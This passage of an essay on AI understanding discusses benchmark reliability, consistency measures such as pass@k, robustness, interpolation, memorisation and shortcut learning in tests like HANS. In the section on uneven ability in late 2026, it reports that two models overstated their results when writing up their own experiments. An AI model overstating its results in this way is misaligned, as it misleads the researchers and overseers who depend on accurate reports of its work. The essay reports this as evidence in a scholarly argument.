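The models have improved a great deal since then. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of the mistakes that leading models still made on older benchmarks, many of which researchers regarded as solved. On most of these benchmarks, more than half of the apparent mistakes came from wrong labels or badly posed questions. After the benchmarks were cleaned, almost every model still made genuine mistakes on almost every one, except for some very easy sets of arithmetic problems. Wrong labels are also a problem for Leyton-Brown and Shoham's kind of test,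 because an answer key that is wrong about one question in 50 can't show that a system errs only once in 1,000.

Random sampling can also miss isolated gaps in an ability. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, instead checks every case up to a certain size and records the largest size a model reaches without a mistake, which he calls its zero-error horizon. Answering with a bare number and no calculator, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126, a total of 15,876 products. It then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. It also misjudged whether the string 11000 contains an even number of 1s.

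Suppose this was the only mistake among the 16,129 products of numbers up to 127. A random test of 2,995 questions would miss it about 83% of the time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's statistics allow for this, since a ceiling of 0.001 permits an error rate about 16 times as high. But a bank might care more about the exception than the rate. Exhaustive checking is possible only in small domains, and even there the result depends on the question's wording. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had a horizon of 15 with one wording and 12 with another.

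The kind of mistake a model makes matters as well as how many it makes. A smaller Qwen model gave 42 as the product of 1 and 21, which suggests that it had memorised parts of the multiplication table and confused two entries. A larger one gave 1,006 for 34 × 29, which is 986. The last digit is right and the answer is exactly 20 too high, as if the model had carried wrongly. Sato takes this as a sign that the larger model had learned the rules but slipped in applying them. GPT-5.2's answer was out by exactly 100, which fits the same interpretation. People who understand long multiplication make slips like this, so the two Qwen errors shouldn't count equally against understanding, even though a test would mark both wrong.

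How reliable a system looks also depends on the success rate we require. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sorts tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure in February 2026, the estimate was about 14.5 hours at 50% but only about one hour at 80%. METR warns that its current tasks can't support reliable estimates above 16 hours.

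### Repeating the same task

An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, may succeed at a task and then fail when given exactly the same task again. Several recent papers use "reliability" to mean steady performance across such repeats. "Consistency" is a clearer name for this property, which differs from Tamir and Shech's reliability because a repeated task is not a new case.

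Researchers commonly report two figures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If an agent has probability *p* of completing a certain task on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

At *p* = 0.8 and three attempts, these come to 0.992 and 0.512, so the same agent can look almost perfect or rather poor. In practice researchers don't know *p*. They run the agent *n* times, count *c* successes, and calculate how often a random choice of *k* of those runs would contain at least one success, or nothing but successes:

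pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With three successes in ten runs and *k* = 3, the estimates are about 0.71 and 0.008. Researchers then average each estimate over all the tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the gap between one-attempt success and pass@k as a sign that an agent can produce some solutions but doesn't do so consistently. The gap doesn't predict how well the agent would do after further training.

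In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a set of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On the remaining 42% or so, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. These tasks need separating further when judging understanding, because an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts may just have been lucky, while one that succeeds nine times looks more like a person who has lapses.

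Some of the inconsistency came from ambiguous instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 61% to 67%. The original instructions had allowed several reasonable readings, and the grading program accepted only some of them. A competent person might also have chosen different readings on different days, so failures of this sort are weak evidence about whether the agent understood the task. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words helped two smaller models and made a third worse, but all three remained inconsistent.

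Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. If p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task, their score for consistency of outcome is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 for outcome consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They found that outcome consistency was modest in all the models, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They also found that reliability, which they define broadly to include robustness and well-judged confidence as well as consistency, had improved far less than accuracy over two years.

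A system that consistently fails counts as consistent by this measure. On 26 airline customer-service tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page reports an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761 for that 2024 model. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page reports 60.3% and 0.795 for the much stronger model. We can therefore infer very little about understanding from a consistency score unless we also consider accuracy.

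Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency should be measured separately from accuracy. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but agents on realistic tasks are a long way from that. Two agents can both be right 60% of the time although one always solves the same 60% of the tasks and the other has a 60% chance on each. The first agent may well understand some kinds of task and not others, but the second agent's results are harder to interpret.

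Newer agents can be consistent in both success and failure. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analysis tasks. On one class of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it got every task it solved once right all three times. On another class, labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11.1% of the tasks. The failures recurred across attempts, so they look more like a lack of ability than occasional slips.

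### Whether a track record is enough

All these measurements assess the system's outputs without examining how it produces them. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a record of good performance can justify relying on a model when nobody can follow how it reaches its answers.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but not by their track record alone, which he calls "brute inductive" evidence. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody knows how many failed attempts went unpublished. A particular model's record on its test data is better evidence, but he thinks it is still not enough, for two reasons. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave quite differently in use. And in many fields the data have "fat tails", meaning extreme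 cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set leaves out many of the odd cases that will eventually turn up. Scientists could deal with both problems if they could see which features a network relies on, but usually they can't.

Duede also thinks that the usual reasons for trusting instruments or experts don't justify trusting a deep network. We trust a mercury thermometer because of the physical process that moves the mercury, and a simulation because it carries out a procedure based on theory. A deep network offers neither kind of assurance. Duede concludes that a new kind of justification is needed. Grote and colleagues object that he doesn't say what it would be, apart from better tools for looking inside networks.

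Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, defends the opposite approach, arguing that we can be justified in believing a model's output without seeing how the model computed it, as long as we have identified suitable indicators that the process is reliable. According to Grote and colleagues, computational reliabilists look for formal checks and benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and the judgement of relevant experts. This is more than a bare track record, though none of it requires examining the model's internal workings. Grote and colleagues suggest that worries about those workings may even be "a red herring" if the model's test data represent the conditions of use and the right safeguards surround it. But they also object that the last two indicators depend on a field already knowing how to use such models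 well, while doctors and judges, for instance, are still arguing about how much weight to give the models.

Duede's two reasons have less force against reliability in Tamir and Shech's sense. An answer is either absurd or not, so the calculation that led to 2,995 questions works for any distribution, including one with fat tails, as long as later cases come from the same distribution as the test. Networks that do equally well on a large enough test will have similar error rates on further cases from that source, even if they fail on different ones. Fat tails matter much more when the size of an error counts. A model that predicts flood heights might be accurate on thousands of ordinary days but wrong by several metres during a rare flood.

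His reasons are stronger when the source changes, and a track record can't show that the next case will come from the same source as the last. Scorzato argues more generally that every estimate of error rests on assumptions that data alone can't fully justify. Newton's laws, for example, passed extensive tests for over two centuries before physicists found that they do not always hold. Scorzato concludes that interpretability is a precondition for assessing any model's reliability. That seems too strong for cases from the same source. A hospital that keeps the same scanner, the same procedures and a similar mix of patients has some reason to expect the network to keep performing as it has, and it can check that these conditions still hold without looking inside the network.

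### Reliability without understanding

People can decide whether to rely on a system without settling whether it understands anything. A pocket calculator multiplies three-digit numbers without error and gives the same answer every time, so it would score higher than GPT-5.2 on Sato's test and get a perfect score for consistency. Few people think it understands multiplication, so a perfect score on these tests is weak evidence of understanding.

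Testing a network on fresh cases rules out the possibility that it succeeds without understanding by memorising the training cases, unless the test questions have leaked into the training data. Such tests are much worse at ruling out success that depends on a coincidence in the data source. Suppose that every cat in a collection of snapshots is lying on a sofa, and no other animal is. A network that detects sofas will have low error on both training and test images from that collection. A few photographs of cats on lawns would do far more to show whether the network detects cats or sofas than another 3,000 snapshots from the same collection, which would only measure its success more precisely.

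## Robust success on new kinds of task

Testing a network on a different kind of task can expose a coincidence that testing it on more snapshots would not, however many were used. For example, a network that had learned to detect sofas would be little use for finding cats in cartoons. Tamir and Shech consider success on different kinds of task especially strong evidence of understanding. They describe reliability as depth of ability at one kind of task and robustness as breadth across several. Besides Hills, they cite Wilkenfeld, who thinks that someone with real understanding can apply it to a new range of cases, for instance by drawing a new consequence from a mathematical theory or finding a wholly new proof.

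The likelihood ratio helps explain why success on many kinds of task might be better evidence of understanding than greater success on one kind. A system that understands how to identify cats will often recognise them in cartoons, while a system that memorised photographs or relied on the furniture in them rarely will. But this holds only if the new task doesn't contain the same coincidence. If the cartoons also show every cat on a sofa, a system that detects sofas will still succeed.

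### Measuring transfer by the training it saves

Tamir and Shech consider a pretrained network's representation more robust when the network needs fewer new training examples to learn a new task.

Suppose a programmer wants to tell Siamese cats from Burmese with an error of at most 5%. Starting from random parameters, this takes 10,000 labelled photographs. Starting from a pretrained network, it takes 500. One simple score is the share of labelled photographs that pretraining saves:

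saving = 1 − (examples needed after pretraining) / (examples needed from scratch) = 1 − 500/10,000 = 0.95

A score of 0 means pretraining didn't help, and 1 means the network needed no further examples. Tamir and Shech give no formula, and the score from this one depends on the error the programmer aims for. If reaching an error of 1% took 40,000 photographs from scratch and 20,000 after pretraining, the same network would score only 0.5.

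The source of the saving is also unclear. Almost any large collection of pictures will train a network to detect edges and textures, which help with almost any visual task. The programmer could separate these general benefits from anything specific to cats by pretraining a second network on the same number of photographs of vehicles. If that network then needed 700 cat photographs, it would score 0.93. Pretraining on pictures that included cats would have saved only 200 more labels than pretraining on vehicles, so the 0.95 would be very weak evidence that the first network had learned anything specific to cats during pretraining.

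The score also leaves out pretraining, which might have used five million pictures. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that any measure of intelligence must control for a system's built-in knowledge and its experience. With unlimited amounts of either, developers could produce great skill at any number of tasks in a system that barely generalises. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Understanding doesn't require that efficiency, since a student who learns calculus slowly can still understand it. Heavy pretraining therefore doesn't count directly against understanding, but it may mean that the task wasn't new to the system. If the five million pictures included 20,000 labelled Siamese and Burmese cats, fine-tuning may only have recovered something the network had already learned.

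The comparison with people is also loose. We expect a child to need far fewer than 500 labelled drawings to recognise a cartoon cat. Large language models come closer to this expectation, because they can often attempt a new task after a plain instruction. But every model that succeeds this way gets a saving of 1, so researchers have to compare error rates instead.

Robustness can conflict with information relevance. A network that only has to detect cats does best on information relevance if it discards the colour of their coats, but colour is very useful for a new task such as telling Siamese cats from Burmese. Tamir and Shech acknowledge this trade-off in a footnote and suggest that the information a pretrained representation keeps need only be mostly relevant.

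### Stability under changed conditions

Machine-learning researchers usually mean something else by "robustness". The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote found the term in use for many different properties and proposed a definition to cover them. On their account, one thing is robust to another if relevant changes in the second do not alter the first by more than a set tolerance:

d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D

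Here *T* is whatever should stay stable, such as a network's accuracy, and *Tₘ* is its value after someone sets the changing condition to *m*. *D* is the range of conditions that matter, *d* measures the difference and *α* is the tolerance. Suppose the network at the cat gate is right 95% of the time in sunshine, 93% in rain and 84% at dusk. With a tolerance of five percentage points, its accuracy is robust to rain but not to dusk.

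On Freiesleben and Grote's definition, a network is either robust or not once the range and the tolerance are fixed, whereas Tamir and Shech's robustness comes in degrees. Freiesleben and Grote also test a network as it stands and treat retraining as a way to improve it, but Tamir and Shech use the amount of retraining to measure robustness. A network that is right half the time under all conditions would satisfy Freiesleben and Grote's definition, so they think it is worth asking whether a model is robust only if it already does well on data like its training data.

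One of their examples is a model that graded images of the eye for signs of diabetic retinopathy as well as certified ophthalmologists did. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light. The task was the same, but the conditions had changed. In other cases, the right answers change. Loss of smell was a clear sign of COVID-19 in 2020 but a less clear one by the end of 2022, after the virus had mutated. A model that still relied on it would be out of date, which is a different fault from never having understood the task.

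The two senses overlap, because Tamir and Shech also count success on data from a different source as robustness. A network that moves from pet owners' snapshots to a night-time security camera still has the task of detecting cats. Its success would suggest that it doesn't depend on daylight or household backgrounds. Success at sorting cats by breed would instead suggest that its representation holds information useful for more than one task. It would be better to report the two results separately.

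### New cases and new tasks

Identifying a cartoon cat seems to be a new case of the same task if we describe the task as identifying cats, but a new task if we describe it as identifying cats in photographs. If the description decided this, anyone could make reliability count as robustness by describing the original task more narrowly. Tamir and Shech accept that there may be no precise boundary between new cases and new tasks, but for machine learning they propose looking at the distribution of the data instead of the wording of the task.

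This criterion does help to separate new tasks from new cases. Further cartoons are only new cases for a network trained on photographs and 4,000 cartoons, but they are a new task for a network trained on photographs alone. The same score on cartoons is therefore stronger evidence of understanding in the second network, as it should be. But somebody still has to decide where one source ends and another begins. Snapshots taken in Leeds differ a little from those taken in London, and summer snapshots differ a little from winter ones. Applied strictly, the criterion would make almost every use of a network outside the laboratory a test of robustness. I think it is more useful to treat novelty as a matter of degree and ask how a system without understanding might manage each new task.

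That question is hard to answer for a model trained on much of the internet, because its training data probably contain photographs of cats, cartoons of cats and guides to telling the breeds apart. Open problems in mathematics are a better test, since there should be no published solution to copy. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved conjectures from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

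Even an open problem may already have a solution in an old paper that nobody noticed. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls. A solution counts as evidence of robustness if it was missing from the training data, even if all its ingredients were there. Requiring that it contain nothing familiar would be too strict, because human mathematicians recombine known techniques all the time.

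### Interpolation and extrapolation

Researchers have also tried to define novelty geometrically. Roughly, a system interpolates when it succeeds on cases within the range of its training data, and extrapolates when it succeeds on cases beyond it. Many critics of deep learning think networks can only interpolate.

Since 1998, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has used a simple task to argue that neural networks can fail on inputs unlike their training examples, and he repeats it in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). A network is trained to return the same binary number it receives. All the training examples are even numbers, such as 0010, 1000 and 1010, so they all end in 0. The network then handles new even numbers such as 1100 correctly, but given 1111 it typically returns 1110, and given 0011 it returns 0010. People who see the same examples copy the odd numbers without trouble.

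The network fails because training changes each weight in proportion to the input it carries. The last input is always 0 during training, so the weights leading from it never move from their starting values. The network can also reach a low loss on the last output by always giving 0.

The training examples also fit two rules equally well. One is to copy every digit, and the other is to copy all but the last and then write 0. People prefer the first because they notice that the digits of the input and output match up by position. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that many tasks lack this correspondence. If the inputs were pictures of digits and the outputs were category labels, there would be no single obvious way to "copy", and people would lose their advantage.

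Designers can also build a suitable assumption into a network. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes a convolutional network, which applies the same operation at every position and so treats the last digit like the others. It describes another network that in effect converts the digits into a single number and fits a straight line, which lets it handle numbers of any size.

*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) shows how much the choice of activation function matters. Networks were trained to return a number unchanged, using only numbers between −5 and 5, and then tested on whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 100%, the error was 99.1% with a function that flattens out at both ends, 16.7% with the common function that replaces negative values with zero, and practically zero with no activation function.

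The last network extrapolated perfectly because it could compute only linear functions, and the correct function happened to be linear. It would be odd to say that it understood the task best. Success far outside the training data is therefore good evidence of understanding only if the designers had not built the answer into the network.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) challenged the idea that networks mostly interpolate. They used a standard definition, under which a new case counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training cases. The hull contains every weighted average of those cases, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all.

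With many dimensions, almost nothing new falls inside the hull. Take the 64-by-64 photographs again, with 4,096 dots each. To lie in the hull, a new photograph must at least have no dot that is darker or brighter than that dot ever was in training. If the dots varied independently, the chance of one dot staying within the range of 8,000 training photographs would be 7,999/8,001. The chance of all of them doing so would be

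(7,999/8,001)⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 0.36

So nearly two-thirds of new photographs would fail even this minimum condition, and most of the rest would fail the full condition. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions, the number of training cases needed is roughly 2^(d/2)/d, or about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions.

They found the same pattern in a network's internal representations. They took random subsets of the 512 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet uses to represent an image. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. They concluded that networks in use are already extrapolating, and that whether an input lies outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will do.

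If this account of the geometry is right, though, extrapolation in this sense is too easy to be a sign of understanding. Brightening one pixel in a training photograph to just above its highest value in the training set puts the image outside the hull, but a network that had merely memorised the original might still label it correctly.

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues that natural data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that networks interpolate along this surface. One handwritten 3 can be turned gradually into another through intermediate shapes that all look like digits, whereas averaging the two pictures pixel by pixel usually gives a blur. A network that has learned the surface can interpolate along it even when a new picture lies outside the convex hull of the training pictures in pixel space. Chollet considers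 this enough for local generalisation, to cases close to what the network has seen, but he argues that people can also cope with extreme novelty by using abstraction and reasoning.

A curved road shows how the same case can count as both interpolation and extrapolation. Every point on the road between two villages is between them for a driver, but the points on the bend lie off the straight line that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, makes the same point with two artificial neurons, then tests it on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. A second network compressed the 128 numbers in each classifier's last hidden layer into fewer numbers, then reconstructed the original 128. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the accuracy almost unchanged. In this smaller space,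 the great majority of test cases lay inside the hull of the training cases.

Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make points appear to lie inside a hull when they don't. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and found that popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions made many corners appear to lie inside it. This is less of a concern for Bonnasse-Gahot's test, because the classifiers still worked on the compressed data, so the compression must have preserved most of what they used. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that a test case's closeness to the training cases predicted the network's success better than whether the case lay inside the hull.

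Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, since most predictions of deep networks extrapolate in the convex-hull sense but come close to interpolating on the manifold. He thinks networks are probably poor at going beyond the manifold, because the regularities they pick up often don't extend far past their training data. He regards the dispute as a substitute for the question of understanding, which researchers find harder to define. The most useful idea in the dispute for Tamir and Shech's indicator seems to be distance from the training cases. A network that recognises a leopard after seeing only house cats has done more than one that recognises a slightly larger house cat, whether or not either picture falls inside the convex hull.

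### The objection that the skills are narrow

Marcus also objects that deep-learning systems have the wrong sort of competence, in two ways. Narrow systems do one thing very well, such as playing a board game, but need extensive retraining if the board changes size. "Pointillistic" systems work in many cases but fail unpredictably in others that look much the same. One of his examples is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When it was told that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, its answer was the person's mother's house. In a problem where two of six frogs left a log and three more arrived, its total was seventeen. Marcus thought that systems without detailed internal models of the world would always be pointillistic.

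Tamir and Shech grant that the systems of their time were limited, but reply that they are offering a way to evaluate machines, not claiming that any machine passes. They add that a machine with the understanding Marcus wants might combine several networks, including some that learn an internal model of their surroundings and use it to plan. Their reply is fair, since a narrow system should score low for robustness. They could also have argued that a chess program's failure at cooking tasks is no evidence that it fails to understand chess. Narrowness is better evidence that a system's understanding is limited in scope than that it understands nothing.

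Much of the charge of narrowness no longer applies to general-purpose models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, a single model scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games. It also operates ordinary desktop software, writes programs and analyses scientific data. None of the systems Marcus discussed in 2020 could handle nearly as wide a range of tasks.

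Two doubts remain about how much of this is transfer. Developers may have trained the model on tasks like each of these, in which case its breadth could partly reflect many separate skills. Chollet's warning about unlimited experience applies here, and outsiders can't tell whether this happened without knowing the training data. Scores can also depend on the software around the model. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the organisation behind the puzzles recorded 62.7% in its standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system. The standard setup might have been awkward for the model, or the adapter might have contributed to the higher score, so anyone crediting understanding should say which combination of model and software they mean.

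### Uneven ability in late 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved.

A month later, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reported a test in which models had to invent a method for training other models. The standard was a recent human method that the models had not encountered. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already encountered the method. The company Prime Intellect also ran trials of AI research with several models,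 and found that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that the winning components all resembled existing ones.

Epoch AI's two tests involved different models, so these results do not show one system excelling at mathematics and failing at research. Comparisons within one model are safer. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics, the highest score so far, and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167, so Astra's performance is only mildly uneven. The much larger gap between Astra's 97.6% and its 3% on the open Erdős problems mostly reflects how hard those problems are, since nobody had solved them. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, found that Astra solved seven of ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and that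 a more elaborate system built on Astra solved nine.

Most people would fail both of Epoch AI's tests, including many who understand a good deal of mathematics or machine learning. Failing to invent a new training method is therefore very weak evidence against understanding. Suppose that 99% of people who understand machine learning would fail, along with everyone who doesn't. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that someone understood it, learning that they failed should lower that only to about 49.7%. A person's success on Tier 4 is much more informative, because hardly anyone could solve the problems without understanding the mathematics. How informative a machine's success is depends on how else it might have found the answers.

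Some of the models' other failures are more telling. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 overstated their results in writing up their experiments. Inventing a good method takes unusual talent, but a competent researcher can normally tell a small gain from a large one. The models might still have overstated their results because training rewarded confident reports, rather than because they misread the data. GPT-5.2's mistake about whether 11000 contains an even number of 1s is stranger, because it could multiply every pair of numbers up to 126, and almost any person who can do that can also tell whether a short string has an even number of 1s.

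Freeborn describes two natural reactions to this mix of successes and failures. One is that the models could hardly succeed at the hard tasks without understanding. The other is that they could hardly fail at the easy ones if they had any understanding. Both reactions assume that abilities go together in models as they do in people, but Freeborn suggests that the models' competence is fragmented. If so, a model's failure to count 1s is evidence that it doesn't understand parity, but need not cancel the evidence that it understands multiplication. Fragmented competence does make it risky to infer from success at one task that the model will manage the next, even if a person would find the next one easier.

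## Success through memorisation and shortcuts

A network can do well at a task by memorising cases or by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Testing the network on new cases from the same source reveals memorisation but not a shortcut such as the sofas in the cat snapshots. To detect a shortcut, researchers have to guess what it might be and then find or build cases where it gives the wrong answer.

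### Memorising random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much a network can memorise when there is no pattern to learn. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one, so that one frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "cat". A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned the assigned label for every training picture, but it labelled only 9.78% of test pictures correctly, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again got every training picture right, and it labelled 85.75% of test pictures correctly.

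They also proved that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2*n* + *d* parameters to fit any labelling of *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For 8,000 cat photographs of 4,096 pixels each, that is 20,096 parameters, which is tiny compared with the networks people use.

Memorised labels can't explain the 85.75% score on the test pictures, because the network wasn't trained on those pictures. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the experiment shows that a network's architecture can't by itself explain success on new cases, which leaves the data and the training method as possible explanations. Networks can also memorise and learn at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks memorised the wrong ones and still learned the patterns in the correctly labelled pictures.

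Statisticians had expected networks to generalise worse once they were large enough to memorise their training data. According to Freeborn, test error does rise as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit that data, but researchers later found that it falls again in still larger networks, a pattern they call double descent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes it as puzzling that fitting the training data perfectly so often does no harm.

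Random labels also raise a problem for Tamir and Shech's measure of robustness, the amount of new training a network needs for a new task. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that pretraining on random labels sometimes helped networks learn the real labels of other pictures, and sometimes hurt. So a network could need less training for a new task even though its pretraining had taught it nothing true about which pictures belong together.

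### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on much of the internet may have met its test questions there. Suppose a model can answer a share *a* of the questions by its own ability, and has memorised the answers to a randomly leaked share *c*. Its score will be

score = c + (1 − c)a

With *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, the model scores 72% on the leaked test and would score 60% on a fresh one.

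Researchers can estimate how much leaked test questions inflate a model's score by writing a new test to match the old one. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models scored worse on the new problems, and scores tended to fall further for models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word. The leading models of the time scored only slightly worse, so leakage couldn't explain most of their success.

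Another approach is to use questions written after the model was trained. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) did this with a new university entrance exam. A new exam rules out recall of its exact questions, but it usually resembles those of earlier years, so a model may have trained extensively on the same types of question. Students who revise from past exams have this advantage too, and we don't normally take it as a sign that they fail to understand mathematics.

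### Shortcuts in judging what follows from a sentence

In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many examples of shortcuts, which they defined as decision rules that work on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail under harder conditions. In one example, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had seemed to be using the walls' colours, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly.

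Language tests can also contain shortcuts. In the Winograd schema challenge, a model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to, and the designers hoped that this would require common sense. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a question about whether a tree or a roof needs repairing. A model could get it right because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees.

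The best-known test for such shortcuts concerns natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A system could find this out by working out who paid whom, or it could just notice that the hypothesis contains no new words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using three shortcuts:

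- **Word overlap:** accept any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** accept any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** accept any hypothesis that is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

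Training on MNLI, the usual dataset, encourages models to use all three rules, because each is usually right when it applies. The word-overlap rule gives the right answer in 2,158 examples and the wrong one in 261, so it is right about 89% of the time. The other two are right about 95% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates in which it succeeds and five in which it fails, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, making 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the required constructions.

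Four models trained on MNLI each scored at least 93% on the HANS examples where the shortcuts give the right answer. The table shows their scores on the examples where the shortcuts fail, before and after extra training. Guessing would score 50% on these.

| Model | Ordinary MNLI test | Word overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1%, then 26% | 2%, then 74% | 3%, then 100% |
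| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 1%, then 100% | 2%, then 100% | 1%, then 100% |
| SPINN (uses grammatical trees) | 67% | 2%, then 90% | 6%, then 100% | 11%, then 100% |
| BERT (pretrained) | 84% | 16%, then 100% | 4%, then 100% | 16%, then 100% |

BERT always labelled "The doctor saw the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer saw the doctor". The strict word-overlap rule applies to only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples (about 0.6%). Unless the ordinary test is very different from the training set, that rule can explain very little of BERT's 84% on MNLI. A looser tendency to predict entailment when sentences share many words might explain more, but HANS doesn't measure how much.

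For the extra training, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates. BERT could have got its perfect scores by memorising those templates, so they left some sentence types out of the extra training and tested the models on those. BERT got every swapped subject and object right without training on that type, but it got every passive sentence wrong. They also tested BERT on a different set of sentences, each comparing two things. BERT's accuracy where the word-overlap rule fails rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. BERT had learned something more general than the templates, but far less than how English sentences work.

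Five years later, in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on examples from HANS without training them further. On examples where the shortcuts fail, GPT-4 scored 100% for word overlap, 73.5% for subsequences and 80% for constituents. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 42.2%, 6% and 0.8%. HANS had been public for years, so GPT-4's training data might have included it.

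The small model Mistral-7B scored nearly as well as GPT-4 on these cases, with 96.2%, 73.9% and 75.9%. But it scored only between 49% and 58% on cases where the shortcuts give the right answer, so it seems to have tended to answer that a conclusion didn't follow, whether or not it did. A test containing only cases where the shortcuts fail would not have revealed this.

Yuan and colleagues also found that GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when they added an irrelevant true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses. This may be because words such as "not" often accompany contradictions in inference data.

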